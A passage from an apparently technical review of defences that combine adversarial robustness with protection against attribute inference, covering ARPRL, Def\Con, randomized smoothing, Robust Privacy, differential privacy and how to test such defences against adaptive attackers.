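| TRADES with DeepObfuscator | 79% | 84% | 65% |
| ARPRL, α = 0.5 | 79% | 85% | 62% |

On privacy alone, ARPRL is level with DeepObfuscator and clearly ahead of DPFE, a good result for a method that, unlike DeepObfuscator, doesn't need task labels. On robustness alone, ARPRL is slightly behind TRADES without task labels and slightly ahead with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the second result that robust representations outperform adversarial training, but two points in one experiment are weak evidence for such a general claim. They also don't report the clean accuracy of TRADES, although its weight 1/λ lets it trade clean accuracy for robustness.

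The most important comparison is between ARPRL and a combination of TRADES and DeepObfuscator. ARPRL has the same robust accuracy, while its clean accuracy is one point higher and its leakage three points lower. The test set has 50,000 photographs, so sampling error is only about 0.2 points. Results could easily vary more than that between training runs, as the 7-point difference between the two Adult experiments suggests. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the two methods or how many settings they tried for each, so the result is weak evidence that joint training works better than combining existing defences.

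With α = 0.1 and β = 0.45, ARPRL has 88% clean accuracy, 84% robust accuracy and 75% inference accuracy. Without the robustness term, it has the same clean accuracy but 71% inference accuracy. The paper doesn't compare these two results, but they show inference accuracy 4 percentage points higher with the robustness term, which means more leakage at equal clean accuracy. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring a conflict between robustness and privacy, though it is only one pair of runs.

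### Predicting which defences conflict

An owner who already uses one defence may prefer to add another instead of training a new kind of encoder. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a rule called Def\Con that predicts whether two existing defences will work together without any experiments. It goes through these steps, in the order in which the owner applies the defences:

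1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage: on the data before training, during training, or after training.
2. If they do, look at the second defence. If it changes the whole model or all of the data, predict a conflict, because it can undo the first. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.
3. If they act at different stages, check whether the first defence relies on something that is normally an attack. If it doesn't, predict that they are compatible.
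4. If it does, check whether the second defence suppresses that attack, even as a side effect. If so, predict a conflict.

A model's owner can watermark it by planting a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the training data that makes the model give a chosen answer. The owner can later use this backdoor to prove ownership. Adversarial training tends to suppress backdoors, so it can also erase the watermark.

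Duddu and colleagues first tried Def\Con on eight pairs of defences with known results. It was right about seven, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages, had a balanced accuracy of 40%. But they had refined Def\Con using earlier work on such pairs, so 30 new pairs are a better test. They tested these on photographs of clothing and of faces, and counted a conflict if either defence became less effective on either dataset.

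Def\Con was right about 27 of the 30 new pairs, a balanced accuracy of 81%. Tuning the defences in one of the three misclassified pairs made them work together, as predicted, which raised the balanced accuracy to 86%. With that correction, Def\Con classified all 23 compatible pairs correctly but only five of the seven conflicting ones. Always predicting "compatible" would be right for 23 of the 30 pairs, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

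One of the conflicts that Def\Con missed is between adversarial training and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to erase backdoors. Pruning after adversarial training cut robust accuracy from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing and from 37.4% to zero on faces, and tuning did not help. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the weights that store backdoors overlap with those that provide robustness. A model's owner should therefore measure robustness again after adding any later defence, even if Def\Con predicts no conflict.

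None of the eleven defences in these tests protects a private attribute. The closest is a fairness method that makes error rates similar across groups among examples with the same label. Even if it worked perfectly, the output could still reveal as much about the attribute as the label does, as with the conditional methods discussed earlier. Duddu and colleagues also left out all ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including adversarial training with this fairness method.

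Def\Con would predict a conflict between adversarial training and the attribute-hiding game, because both act during training and change the whole model. That prediction is for defences applied unchanged, one after the other, where the second round of training can erase the effect of the first. It has little bearing on ARPRL, which pursues both goals in every round. Duddu and colleagues treat such joint objectives as a separate technique, which can work but often involves a trade-off between each defence's effectiveness and the model's accuracy.

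Later work has tested far more combinations but has not filled this gap. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software that runs defences in sequence and searches for conflicts. They surveyed 35 defences, about 30% of which had no public code from their authors, and got 11 working in the system. They tested more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 and found that the order of defences within a stage can matter. They mention attribute inference as a privacy risk, but all their privacy defences use differential privacy, which they assess by its formal parameters and by membership inference.

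### Other methods that combine robustness and privacy

The closest other joint method from 2025 defends against reconstruction, not attribute inference. In *RepObE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues consider a sender who transmits an image's representation over a radio link that someone may be eavesdropping on. The representation is four 28-by-28 grids of numbers. Before sending it, the sender reorders the rows and columns of each grid using a secret key, and shifts each row and column by an amount that depends on its position. A receiver with the key reverses these steps.

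To make the model robust, Lin and colleagues train it on both unaltered images and PGD examples. One part of the loss brings the representations of an image and its altered version closer together. Another penalises differences between the model's predictions on the two, as TRADES does, but gives more weight to altered images whose predictions are far from the average for their class.

On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.016 (about half the usual one), Lin and colleagues' system had a robust accuracy of 69.0% to 73.0%, depending on how noisy the radio channel was. Ordinary adversarial training reached at most 67.6% and TRADES at most 66.7% on the same channel. The evidence for privacy is much weaker. Lin and colleagues show a few almost unrecognisable reconstructions but give no success rate for the attacker. The accuracies in their inversion experiment measure how well the system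 classifies images, not how much an eavesdropper can recover.

The scrambling probably does little against attribute inference. In the training procedure as described, sender and receiver agree on a key once. A fixed rearrangement removes no information, so an eavesdropper who has scrambled representations of people whose gender is known could train a classifier on them directly. Even a new key for every image would only reorder the numbers in each grid, leaving their average unchanged, and that average might still reveal something about gender. In the face recognition case, the attacker is the legitimate receiver, who has the key and can undo the scrambling.

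*RESFL* (2025) targets private attributes in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. To hide these attributes, it trains the encoder against an attribute classifier by reversing the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder. This part of the method doesn't protect against altered inputs.

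## Certified robustness as protection against attribute inference

The joint methods so far treat robustness and privacy as separate goals, each with its own part of the training. Certified robustness, a proof that a model's prediction cannot change within a given distance of an input, can serve both. If a health service would give the same answer for every patient record within that distance, someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of those records produced it. This hides small details of the input, including attributes carried by fragile features, but not large ones.

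### Randomized smoothing

A failed PGD attack does not prove that a prediction is robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a proof for networks of any size by adding noise to the input:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the copies. The most common answer becomes the prediction.
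3. Classify a second, larger batch of noisy copies, and use it to compute a lower confidence bound p on the true share of copies that get this answer.
4. If p is above ½, return the answer with the radius R below. Otherwise, abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Changing the input by a distance d moves the centre of the noise by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the share of copies that get the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above ½ as long as d is less than R.

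Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph "smiling". With 99% confidence, the true share of noisy copies that get this label is at least 98.0%. Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05, so the certified radius R is about 1.03 in the ℓ2 norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is roughly enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. If all 1,000 copies had agreed, the bound would be only 99.5% and the radius 1.30. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 copies, even if they all agree.

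On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a check that requires less computation. On average, at most a chosen share of inputs pass this check after an attacker has changed their prediction. But the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input or group, so it would be a weak privacy promise to an individual.

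### Robust Privacy

In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues reinterpret the certificate as a privacy guarantee. Write F(x) for the released prediction. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α,

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < R

They use a game to show what this means for an attacker. The attacker picks any x′ within R of x. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between x and x′ and shows the attacker the prediction for the chosen input, and the attacker guesses which input it was. If the predictions for x and x′ are equal, the attacker learns nothing and is right half the time. The predictions differ with probability at most α, so the attacker's chance of being right is within α/2 of one half. With α at 1%, the attacker is right at most 50.5% of the time.

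This bound applies to the exact smoothed prediction, which nobody can compute for a neural network. A real service estimates it by a vote over a limited number of noisy copies. For an x′ just inside the radius, the winning class's true share may be barely above half, so the vote could pick a different class almost half the time. The attacker could then be right nearly 75% of the time. If the service abstains on close votes, it will usually answer for x and abstain for x′, so the attacker can distinguish them almost perfectly. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness as a way to force abstentions, and suggest certifying a radius within which the winning class keeps a clear margin.

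The attribute version assumes that the attacker knows everything about a person except one number x₁, such as age. The values that remain possible after seeing the prediction y are

{ z : F(z, other attributes) = y }

If only x₁ changes, and by less than R, the input stays inside the certified ball. So with confidence 1 − α, this set contains every permitted value between x₁ − R and x₁ + R. That interval has length 2R unless it extends past the range of possible values.

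### Age and faces

Jin and colleagues tested the attribute version on 100,000 health insurance records. The model predicts whether a patient is high-risk, and the attacker tries to infer the age of patients labeled high-risk. The attacker fixes the patient's other attributes and queries the model with different ages to find the youngest that still gets this label. The search stops at 60, so the interval runs from that age to 60. The table gives results with 5,000 noisy copies per query.

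| Noise σ | Median interval of possible ages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 23.50 years | 100% |
| 0.1 | 23.42 years | 99.86% |
| 0.6 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| 1.0 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

At the median, the attacker can narrow a patient's age to between about 36 and 60 without smoothing, and to between 30 and 60 with the most noise. That is a modest privacy gain for a loss of almost 16 points of accuracy, especially since always answering "not high-risk" would be right for 63% of patients. But the search leaves out ages over 60, so the gain may be larger.

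The certified radius is a poor measure of how much protection smoothing adds. At σ = 0.1, the median radius was 4.97, apparently in years, which guarantees an interval of about 10 years, but the interval was already 23.5 years without smoothing. Using 5,000 copies instead of 1,000 raised the median radius from 4.15 to 4.97, almost exactly the increase that the formula gives when all copies agree. The extra copies tightened the proof without changing the smoothed classifier. At σ = 1.0, they also widened the measured interval from 28.37 to 29.96 years, perhaps because the service abstained less often.

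The second experiment concerns model inversion, so it is only indirect evidence about attribute inference. The attacker sees just the predicted name for each query and tries to reconstruct the faces of 100 of the 1,000 people that a network recognises. To do this, the attacker makes small changes to a synthetic face and watches for changes in the predicted name. Smoothing makes those changes in the name rarer. Jin and colleagues compared smoothing over 100 copies with DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, and with randomized response, which sometimes replaces the answer with a random one.

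| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomized response, 95% of answers kept | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, attack success fell to 4%. Smoothing clearly beat both alternatives, but the DP-SGD models had privacy parameters in the millions, far too large for a meaningful guarantee. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a model with meaningful differential privacy would do.

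These results are compatible with the earlier finding that robust models are easier to invert, because the attackers in that work had the model's weights and followed its gradients. Smoothing hides information only from attackers who must query the model through the service, since anyone with the weights can run the network without the noise.

### What the guarantee leaves exposed

The guarantee covers only the predicted label, so confidence scores and vote shares can still change within the ball. The owner should also keep the radius secret. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with two classes, the radius equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the classifier, the label, the radius and every attribute but one could usually solve for the missing value. Smoothing also leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged, so its certificates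 describe privacy that people already had without smoothing.

A certificate doesn't protect an attribute if changing that attribute moves the input further than the certified radius R. Suppose gender is one field in a record and splits the population evenly. After standard scaling, switching it moves the record by 2 units, so with σ = 0.5 the owner would need a radius above 4σ. Changing the apparent gender in a photograph will usually move the image much further than the radius of 1.03 in the earlier example. The attack by Struppek and colleagues compares faces edited in this way, so a certificate of this size gives no guarantee against it.

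An attacker can also still use the label to guess an attribute correlated with it in the population. The game does not measure this risk because it compares only two nearby inputs, each equally likely.

The guarantee also does not cover a shared representation z, since z can differ between two photographs that get the same label. *FARE* (2022) sets out requirements for a different certificate, which would limit how differently any classifier built on a representation can treat two groups, and therefore any attacker's advantage. The certificate must hold with high probability for a finite sample, without assumptions about the data distribution. It does not cover altered inputs.

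Someone can also copy a smoothed model by training another network on its answers, a process called distillation. In Jin and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, more noise made both the copy and the original less accurate. They conclude that smoothing hides local detail around each query while leaving the model's overall behaviour open to copying.

### What differential privacy promises about attributes

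Differential privacy protects the people in a training set, whereas Robust Privacy protects the person whose data someone submits to the model. A randomized training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ S ) + δ

Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the perturbation budget. Smaller values give more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. DP-SGD achieves (ε, δ)-differential privacy by clipping each record's gradient to a maximum length and adding Gaussian noise before every update.

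The protection an attribute gets depends on how "neighbouring" datasets are defined. Most software uses add/remove adjacency, in which one dataset has an extra record, so the guarantee concerns whether someone took part. An attacker who already knows that a woman took part and wants to know her diagnosis is comparing two datasets with different versions of her record, which is substitute adjacency. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so ε can double under this definition.

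Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured this gap in *Beyond Membership* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). In each test they trained 2,500 models, half with one version of a record and half with another, and tried to tell the two groups apart. When they fine-tuned the last layer of an image network, the leakage exceeded the add/remove guarantee but was consistent with the substitute guarantee. They designed or selected the records to be easy to distinguish, so ordinary records may leak less. For networks trained from scratch on shopping data, the leakage exceeded the add/remove guarantee when attacks manipulated gradients directly, but not when they could only change the input record.

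*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) cites a formula that limits inference accuracy to (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). The paper's own theorem gives a limit that depends on how well the attacker could guess beforehand and applies under either kind of adjacency. For an evenly split attribute and negligible δ, this limit under add/remove adjacency is 1 − ½e^(−ε) for the values of ε below.

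| Add/remove ε | Simple formula with ε | Simple formula with 2ε | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 97.5% |

The first column of percentages is too optimistic for attributes. For example, a procedure could release one bit that is 1 with probability 50% if a person is absent, 81.6% if they are present with u = 1, and 18.4% if they are present with u = 0. This procedure satisfies add/remove differential privacy with ε = 1, yet an attacker who knows that the person is present can guess u correctly 81.6% of the time.

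A large ε can still give useful protection in some cases. The state-level data from the 2020 US Census have an ε of 10.6. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that an attacker could beat guessing by up to 52 percentage points in the worst case, but by less than 0.001 points when trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000. These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

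No value of ε above zero rules out inference from general patterns. In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2010) used differentially private counts from the Adult census data to build a simple classifier that predicts people's occupation or marital status from their other details. It was about as accurate for people outside the data as for those in it. This doesn't violate differential privacy, because the classifier would be much the same without any one person's record. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes inferring sensitive traits from someone's public "Likes", and attributes the loss of privacy to the Likes being public. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) similarly notes that a private study linking smoking to lung disease still lets others infer a known smoker's risk.

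A face encoder trained with differential privacy can therefore still put gender into every representation, because the guarantee limits only what the encoder reveals about its training photographs and doesn't limit what z reveals about a new photograph.

### Noise for privacy and robustness

Randomized smoothing itself grew out of differential privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, present a method called PixelDP that treats a photograph as a database and its pixels as the records. A noise layer makes the network's scores differentially private with respect to small changes in the pixels. If the average score of the top class exceeds

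e^(2ε) · (runner-up's average score) + (1 + e^ε) · δ

no change within the chosen distance can alter the prediction. With ε = 0.5 and negligible δ, the top score must be at least 2.72 times the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues later proved larger radii for Gaussian noise without using differential privacy.

Lecuyer and colleagues stress that this doesn't protect the training data, but it could protect details of the input beyond the label, a use they don't test. Further computation on a differentially private output can't weaken its guarantee, so a representation taken after the noise layer would also hide small changes to the photograph. The protection would weaken if the owner shared several noisy versions of the same photograph, and it would hide gender only if the permitted changes were large enough to alter it.

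DP-CERT, from *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023), combines private training with smoothing. It makes noisy or adversarial copies of each training image and averages their gradients before clipping. The copies then count as one record, so they use no extra privacy budget. Smoothing the trained model doesn't use any either. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results with σ = 0.25 and, for the private models, ε = 3.

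| Training | Clean accuracy, without smoothing | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT, Gaussian copies | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 87.9% | 44.3% |

The ordinary model also did badly, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of training on noisy images rather than the privacy method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DP-SGD had higher certified accuracy than ordinary training (88.3% against 83.6%). Wu and colleagues recommend Gaussian copies when training from scratch because adversarial ones take much more computation and perform little better.

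Jin and colleagues leave combining differential privacy with Robust Privacy to future work, but DP-CERT already does this in part. Any test image with a certified radius of 0.25 also meets the definition of Robust Privacy at that radius, so at least 44.3% of CIFAR-10 test images meet it.

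## Testing a joint defence against adaptive attackers

Most joint defences, including ARPRL, have no certificate, so the evidence for them comes from attacks that failed. A failed attack is good evidence only if the attacker was strong and knew the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the owner trained the encoder and uses that knowledge to design both the adversarial examples and the attribute inference attack. In model inversion, adapting the attack raised the measured leakage of one defence from 10.5% to 69.2%.

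### Training new attribute attackers

When an encoder is trained against an attribute classifier g, the accuracy of g at the end of training is an unreliable measure of privacy. The classifier may be too weak to find the attribute, as in the earlier XOR example, and it has to keep adapting to a changing encoder. A real attacker can train against a fixed encoder for as long as necessary. A tester should therefore freeze the encoder and train new attribute classifiers from scratch on its representations.

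In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small recurrent network to predict whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, while training its encoder against a classifier that predicted the writer's race. The race labels were estimated from location and wording. After 50 passes through the data, the classifier was 49.0% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the same tweets after the encoder was finished, reached 56.0%.

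The new attacker did even better, at 59.7%, on tweets that weren't used to train the encoder. The encoder had apparently learned to hide race best in the tweets it was trained on. A privacy test should therefore use people whose data the encoder has never processed.

The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes. In every row of the table, the classifier used in training ended up near 50%.

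| Task | Attribute | New attacker, no defence | New attacker, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative emoji | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For race in the first row, the defence removed more than half of the attacker's lead over guessing. For gender it removed only about a sixth, although judging by the training score it had removed all of it. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger attribute classifiers, with up to 8,000 hidden units, a heavier weight on privacy, and several classifiers at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely.

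New attackers should also vary in size, although size doesn't always matter. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) inferred the gender of people in photographs from an object recogniser's scores. An attacker with one layer was 68.8% accurate, and three larger ones were between 70.5% and 71.0%. Training the largest attacker on only a quarter of the data lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 68.5%. But for the face representations that Öztürk and colleagues tested, a linear classifier missed most of the leak that a small neural network found. Nobody can know in advance whether size will matter, and Wang and colleagues advise treating any measured leakage as a lower bound.

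A larger attacker can do worse than a smaller one. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital notes and trained it to hide the patient's recorded race from one vector, the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The test set had five equally common groups, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. New attackers got 20.3% with a linear classifier and 20.6% with a neural network, so the defence seemed to work. But when the attackers used the average of the internal states over the whole prompt, the linear classifier was about 32% accurate. The neural network's accuracy was only 27% on at least one version of that average.

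The success on the first vector was also smaller than it looks, because there was little leakage to remove. Without the defence, the two attackers reached only 23.0% and 21.9% accuracy on that vector from the fine-tuned model. Another attacker inferred race from the finished summaries 29.9% of the time, more than either attacker achieved from the vector, with or without the defence. A tester should attack everything that leaves the system, including the outputs.

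The result also depended on when training stopped. Liu and colleagues got their best result after 1,200 training steps, but after 2,000 steps the two attackers were back at 22.7% and 22.8%. The owner should therefore use separate validation data to choose when to stop training, then test the exact version that people will use.

### What the attacker could guess anyway

An accurate attacker may owe little to the model. Imputation means filling in a missing value from the other facts about a person and general statistics. An imputation attacker picks the value t of the private attribute that is most likely given those facts:

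guess = the t that maximises P(t | other facts)

Jayaraman and Evans use imputation as a baseline because it needs no access to the model. On census records from 2019, always guessing the most common race was correct 78% of the time, and imputation was correct 82% of the time. The best attack that queried the model reached 83%, and it also used the imputation probabilities. The confidence-score attack described earlier for marital status, which ignores how common each value is, was correct about race only 6% of the time.

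The model is more useful to an attacker who has little data. In another experiment, Jayaraman and Evans trained a network on Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knew everything about each patient except ethnicity, and picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table gives the share of those 100 who were Hispanic.

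| Records the attacker has | Imputation, no model | Attack using the model's outputs | Attack using its internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The attack in the last column needs the model's weights. It finds the ten neurons whose activity is most strongly correlated with being Hispanic and takes a weighted average of their activity. Access to the model hardly helps an attacker who has 5,000 records, but it doubles the success of one who has 50. This is because the model has learned the statistics of its training data, and an attacker who lacks those statistics can extract them from the model. Anyone testing a defence should therefore report how much data the attacker had.

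The equivalent for a shared representation is to compare two attackers. The first gets everything a real attacker might know about the person, such as the task label or a first name. The second gets the same facts plus the representation z. The second attacker's improvement over the first measures what the representation adds. In the simplest case, the first attacker knows nothing about the person and always guesses the most common value, a baseline that ARPRL's attackers sometimes failed to beat.

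Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for outputs. Someone could infer gender 67.7% of the time from the true labels of the objects in a photograph, and 70.5% of the time from the recogniser's scores. But the recogniser makes many mistakes, which ought to make gender harder to infer. When the researchers added errors to the true labels to match the recogniser's accuracy, the accuracy of gender inference fell to 60.5%. The recogniser's scores gave a result ten points higher because the recogniser had learned other cues to gender.

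### Attackers who choose their targets

Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. In the earlier example, two cues, such as hair length and make-up, each match u for 80% of people, and z records only whether the cues match each other. If the attacker already knows a person's hair length from elsewhere, guessing u from it alone is right 80% of the time. Adding z reveals the other cue, but average accuracy stays at exactly 80%. The attacker can now tell which guesses to trust, though, because the guess is right 94% of the time for the 68% of people whose cues match and 50% of the time for everyone else.

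Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, developed attacks that exploit such differences. An attack that does poorly over a whole dataset may do very well on a few groups, so their attacker first looks for those groups. To find them, the attacker measures how the model reacts when only the private attribute changes:

1. Submit a record once as married and once as single, and note the model's confidence each time. This gives a point with two coordinates.
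2. Repeat this for other records in the group.
3. Fit one line through the points where the model predicts a high income and another where it predicts a low income.
4. Measure the angle between the lines. A large angle means that marital status affects the model's confidence differently in the two cases, which makes it easier to infer.

The attacker doesn't need to know anyone's true marital status for this. In the later work on individual records, Kabir and colleagues replaced the group with made-up neighbours, created by slightly changing the target's record. On the Adult census data, they inferred marital status correctly for about 83.5% of records in the quarter with the largest angles. Two different attacks gave almost the same figure.

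That percentage needs to be compared with an imputation baseline for the same quarter. Kabir and colleagues found that these people's closest matches in the data tend to share their marital status, so someone with good census statistics might guess it without the model. The result is still a reason to test for uneven risk, because a low average risk doesn't protect people in an exposed group.

To test a representation, a tester can sort people by the attacker's confidence and report how often the most confident 1% of guesses are right, separately for each value of the attribute. The tester can also compare groups, but should use one set of people to find the group where the attacker is most accurate and another set to measure accuracy in that group. If an attacker has learned nothing, the attribute is evenly split, and there are 20 groups of 100 people, the highest group accuracy will still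 average about 59% by chance.

### When a failed attack means nothing

PGD can miss a damaging change within the perturbation budget because it follows the gradient, and some models have gradients that are zero, very noisy or misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Very confident predictions are one cause. Let m be the lead of the correct class's score over the other in a two-class model. The cross-entropy loss and the size of its slope are

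loss = log(1 + e^(−m)),  slope = 1 / (1 + e^m)

With a lead m of 2, the slope of the loss is 0.12. If the owner multiplies every score by 100, no prediction changes, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the lead is now 200 and the slope is about 10^(−87), which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is now zero, so the search never leaves its starting point. The model looks robust because the attack has stopped working. An attacker can fix this by lowering m directly, since the slope of m is the same however large m is.

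Rounding numbers inside a network can also make the gradient zero, and adding random noise makes it change from one run to the next. A tester should therefore use several attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a loss based on differences between scores, which doesn't depend on their scale;
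- a search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- a random search that alters square patches and looks only at the scores, so a masked gradient can't mislead it.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The second attack needs adapting for ARPRL's tasks because its loss divides by a gap that involves the third- and fourth-highest scores. The grey hair and income tasks have only two classes, and the mortgage task has three. For two classes, a tester can replace that loss with the lead m.

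Restarts help when an attack's success depends on its random starting point. If one run has a 40% chance of fooling the model on some photograph, ten independent runs have a 99.4% chance of fooling it at least once. Real runs aren't fully independent, so the gain is usually smaller. The tester should count the photograph as robust only if every run fails, rather than averaging the results.

If the defence itself is random, the attacker needs to draw the noise many times at each step, compute a gradient for each draw and follow the mean. Scoring also needs to account for repeated attempts. If a noisy model classifies an altered photograph correctly 70% of the time, someone who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Averaging also weakens privacy, because the average of 25 copies of the same representation, each with independent noise, has only a fifth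 of the noise.

Raising the budget can reveal a broken attack, because robust accuracy must then fall. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square. The model gives that square one answer, so robust accuracy can't exceed the share of photographs for which that answer is right. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any photograph with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the model always gives the same answer. If the measured accuracy is above these limits, the attack is missing changes that would make the model answer wrongly.

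Testers should also report robust accuracy for each class separately, which would immediately expose a model that always answers "no grey hair".

### The attacks on ARPRL

Zhang and colleagues evaluated robustness with ten PGD steps of size 0.1. Each step equals the whole perturbation budget on CelebA and is ten times the budget of 0.01 on the other datasets. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the budget.

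When the step size is ten times the budget, every step overshoots the permitted range, and the projection puts each number with a nonzero gradient at one end of its range. Suppose a single number may change by up to 0.01 in either direction, and the classifier is wrong only if the change is between 0.004 and 0.006. If the search starts at 0.01 and the gradient points towards that interval, a step of 0.1 leads to −0.09, which the projection moves to −0.01. The next step leads back to 0.01, and the search alternates between the two ends until it stops. Steps of 0.0025 would reach 0.0075 and then 0.005, which fools the classifier.

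This may have mattered little in practice, because a network's loss is often close to linear over such a small range, and the most damaging change then lies at the ends of the permitted ranges. The 0.1 may also mean a tenth of the budget, which would be a sensible step size. Checking the published code before repeating the experiment should resolve this.

The budget on Adult is also a problem because many of the fields are categories converted to numbers, and nobody can change a marital status code by 0.01. Robust accuracy on these records therefore measures the network's sensitivity to small changes rather than what a dishonest applicant could achieve. A more realistic attack would change whole fields, and only those that an applicant can falsify.

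Zhang and colleagues tried a second attack on CelebA, by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change that makes a wrong class score highest. Robust accuracy was 85% under this attack and 87% under PGD. They call the results close, and acknowledge that they did not try to find the best attack. The 87% matches the result for the encoder trained without the privacy term, which suggests that the second attack never tested the joint defence. That encoder misclassifies 9% of photographs even without an attack, so PGD fooled it on another 4% and the second attack on another 6%. Robust accuracy under both attacks, which counts only photographs that survive both, could therefore be anywhere from 81% to 85%, depending on how much those two groups overlap. The paper describes no AutoAttack results.

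The privacy scores are even less certain. The paper describes no attribute attacker trained after the encoder was finished. If the 57% for gender on CelebA is the accuracy of the small classifier used in training, it is the same kind of figure as the 49% that Elazar and Goldberg found misleading. The code should also show whether it is. Training new attackers on 64-number representations takes little compute and would not require training ARPRL again if someone has kept the encoder.

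The two tests also assume different attackers. PGD needs the encoder's gradients, so the robustness test gives the attacker the encoder, which the attacker doesn't have under ARPRL's threat model. This stricter test is reasonable because encoders can be leaked and some defences run on users' own phones. But the privacy test should then be equally strict, because an attacker with the encoder can compute representations for any number of public photographs with known genders and study how changes to a photograph affect z.

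### Testing both attacks on one model

The attack on robustness has to run through the encoder f and the task classifier h together:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( h(f(x + δ)), y )

A tester who attacks only part of the system can miss input changes that matter. ARPRL's training, for example, searches for changes that lower an estimate of mutual information, which may not be the ones that alter the predicted label. If the owner doesn't know what task the representation will be used for, the tester can attack the representation directly. The tester takes a photograph of a person with grey hair and one of a person without, and alters the first until its representation is as close as possible to the second's. A classifier that treats nearby representations alike will make a mistake, whatever method the later user trained it with.

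Tampering may also expose the private attribute. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 if a measurement of a photograph is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The measurement is 0.95 for women and 0.85 for men, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about gender. If an attacker adds 0.1 to everyone's measurement, it becomes 1.05 for women and 0.95 for men. The output is then 1 for women and 0 for men, which reveals gender perfectly. ARPRL's training does not guard against this attack, so evaluations need to test for it.

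The test is easy to get wrong. If the tester computes each change using the person's true gender, the change itself can carry gender into the representation, and the attacker merely reads back what the tester put in. The attacker doesn't know u, so the change must not depend on it. One valid method is to find a single change δ that works for everyone:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and over g of the accuracy of g( f(x + δ) )

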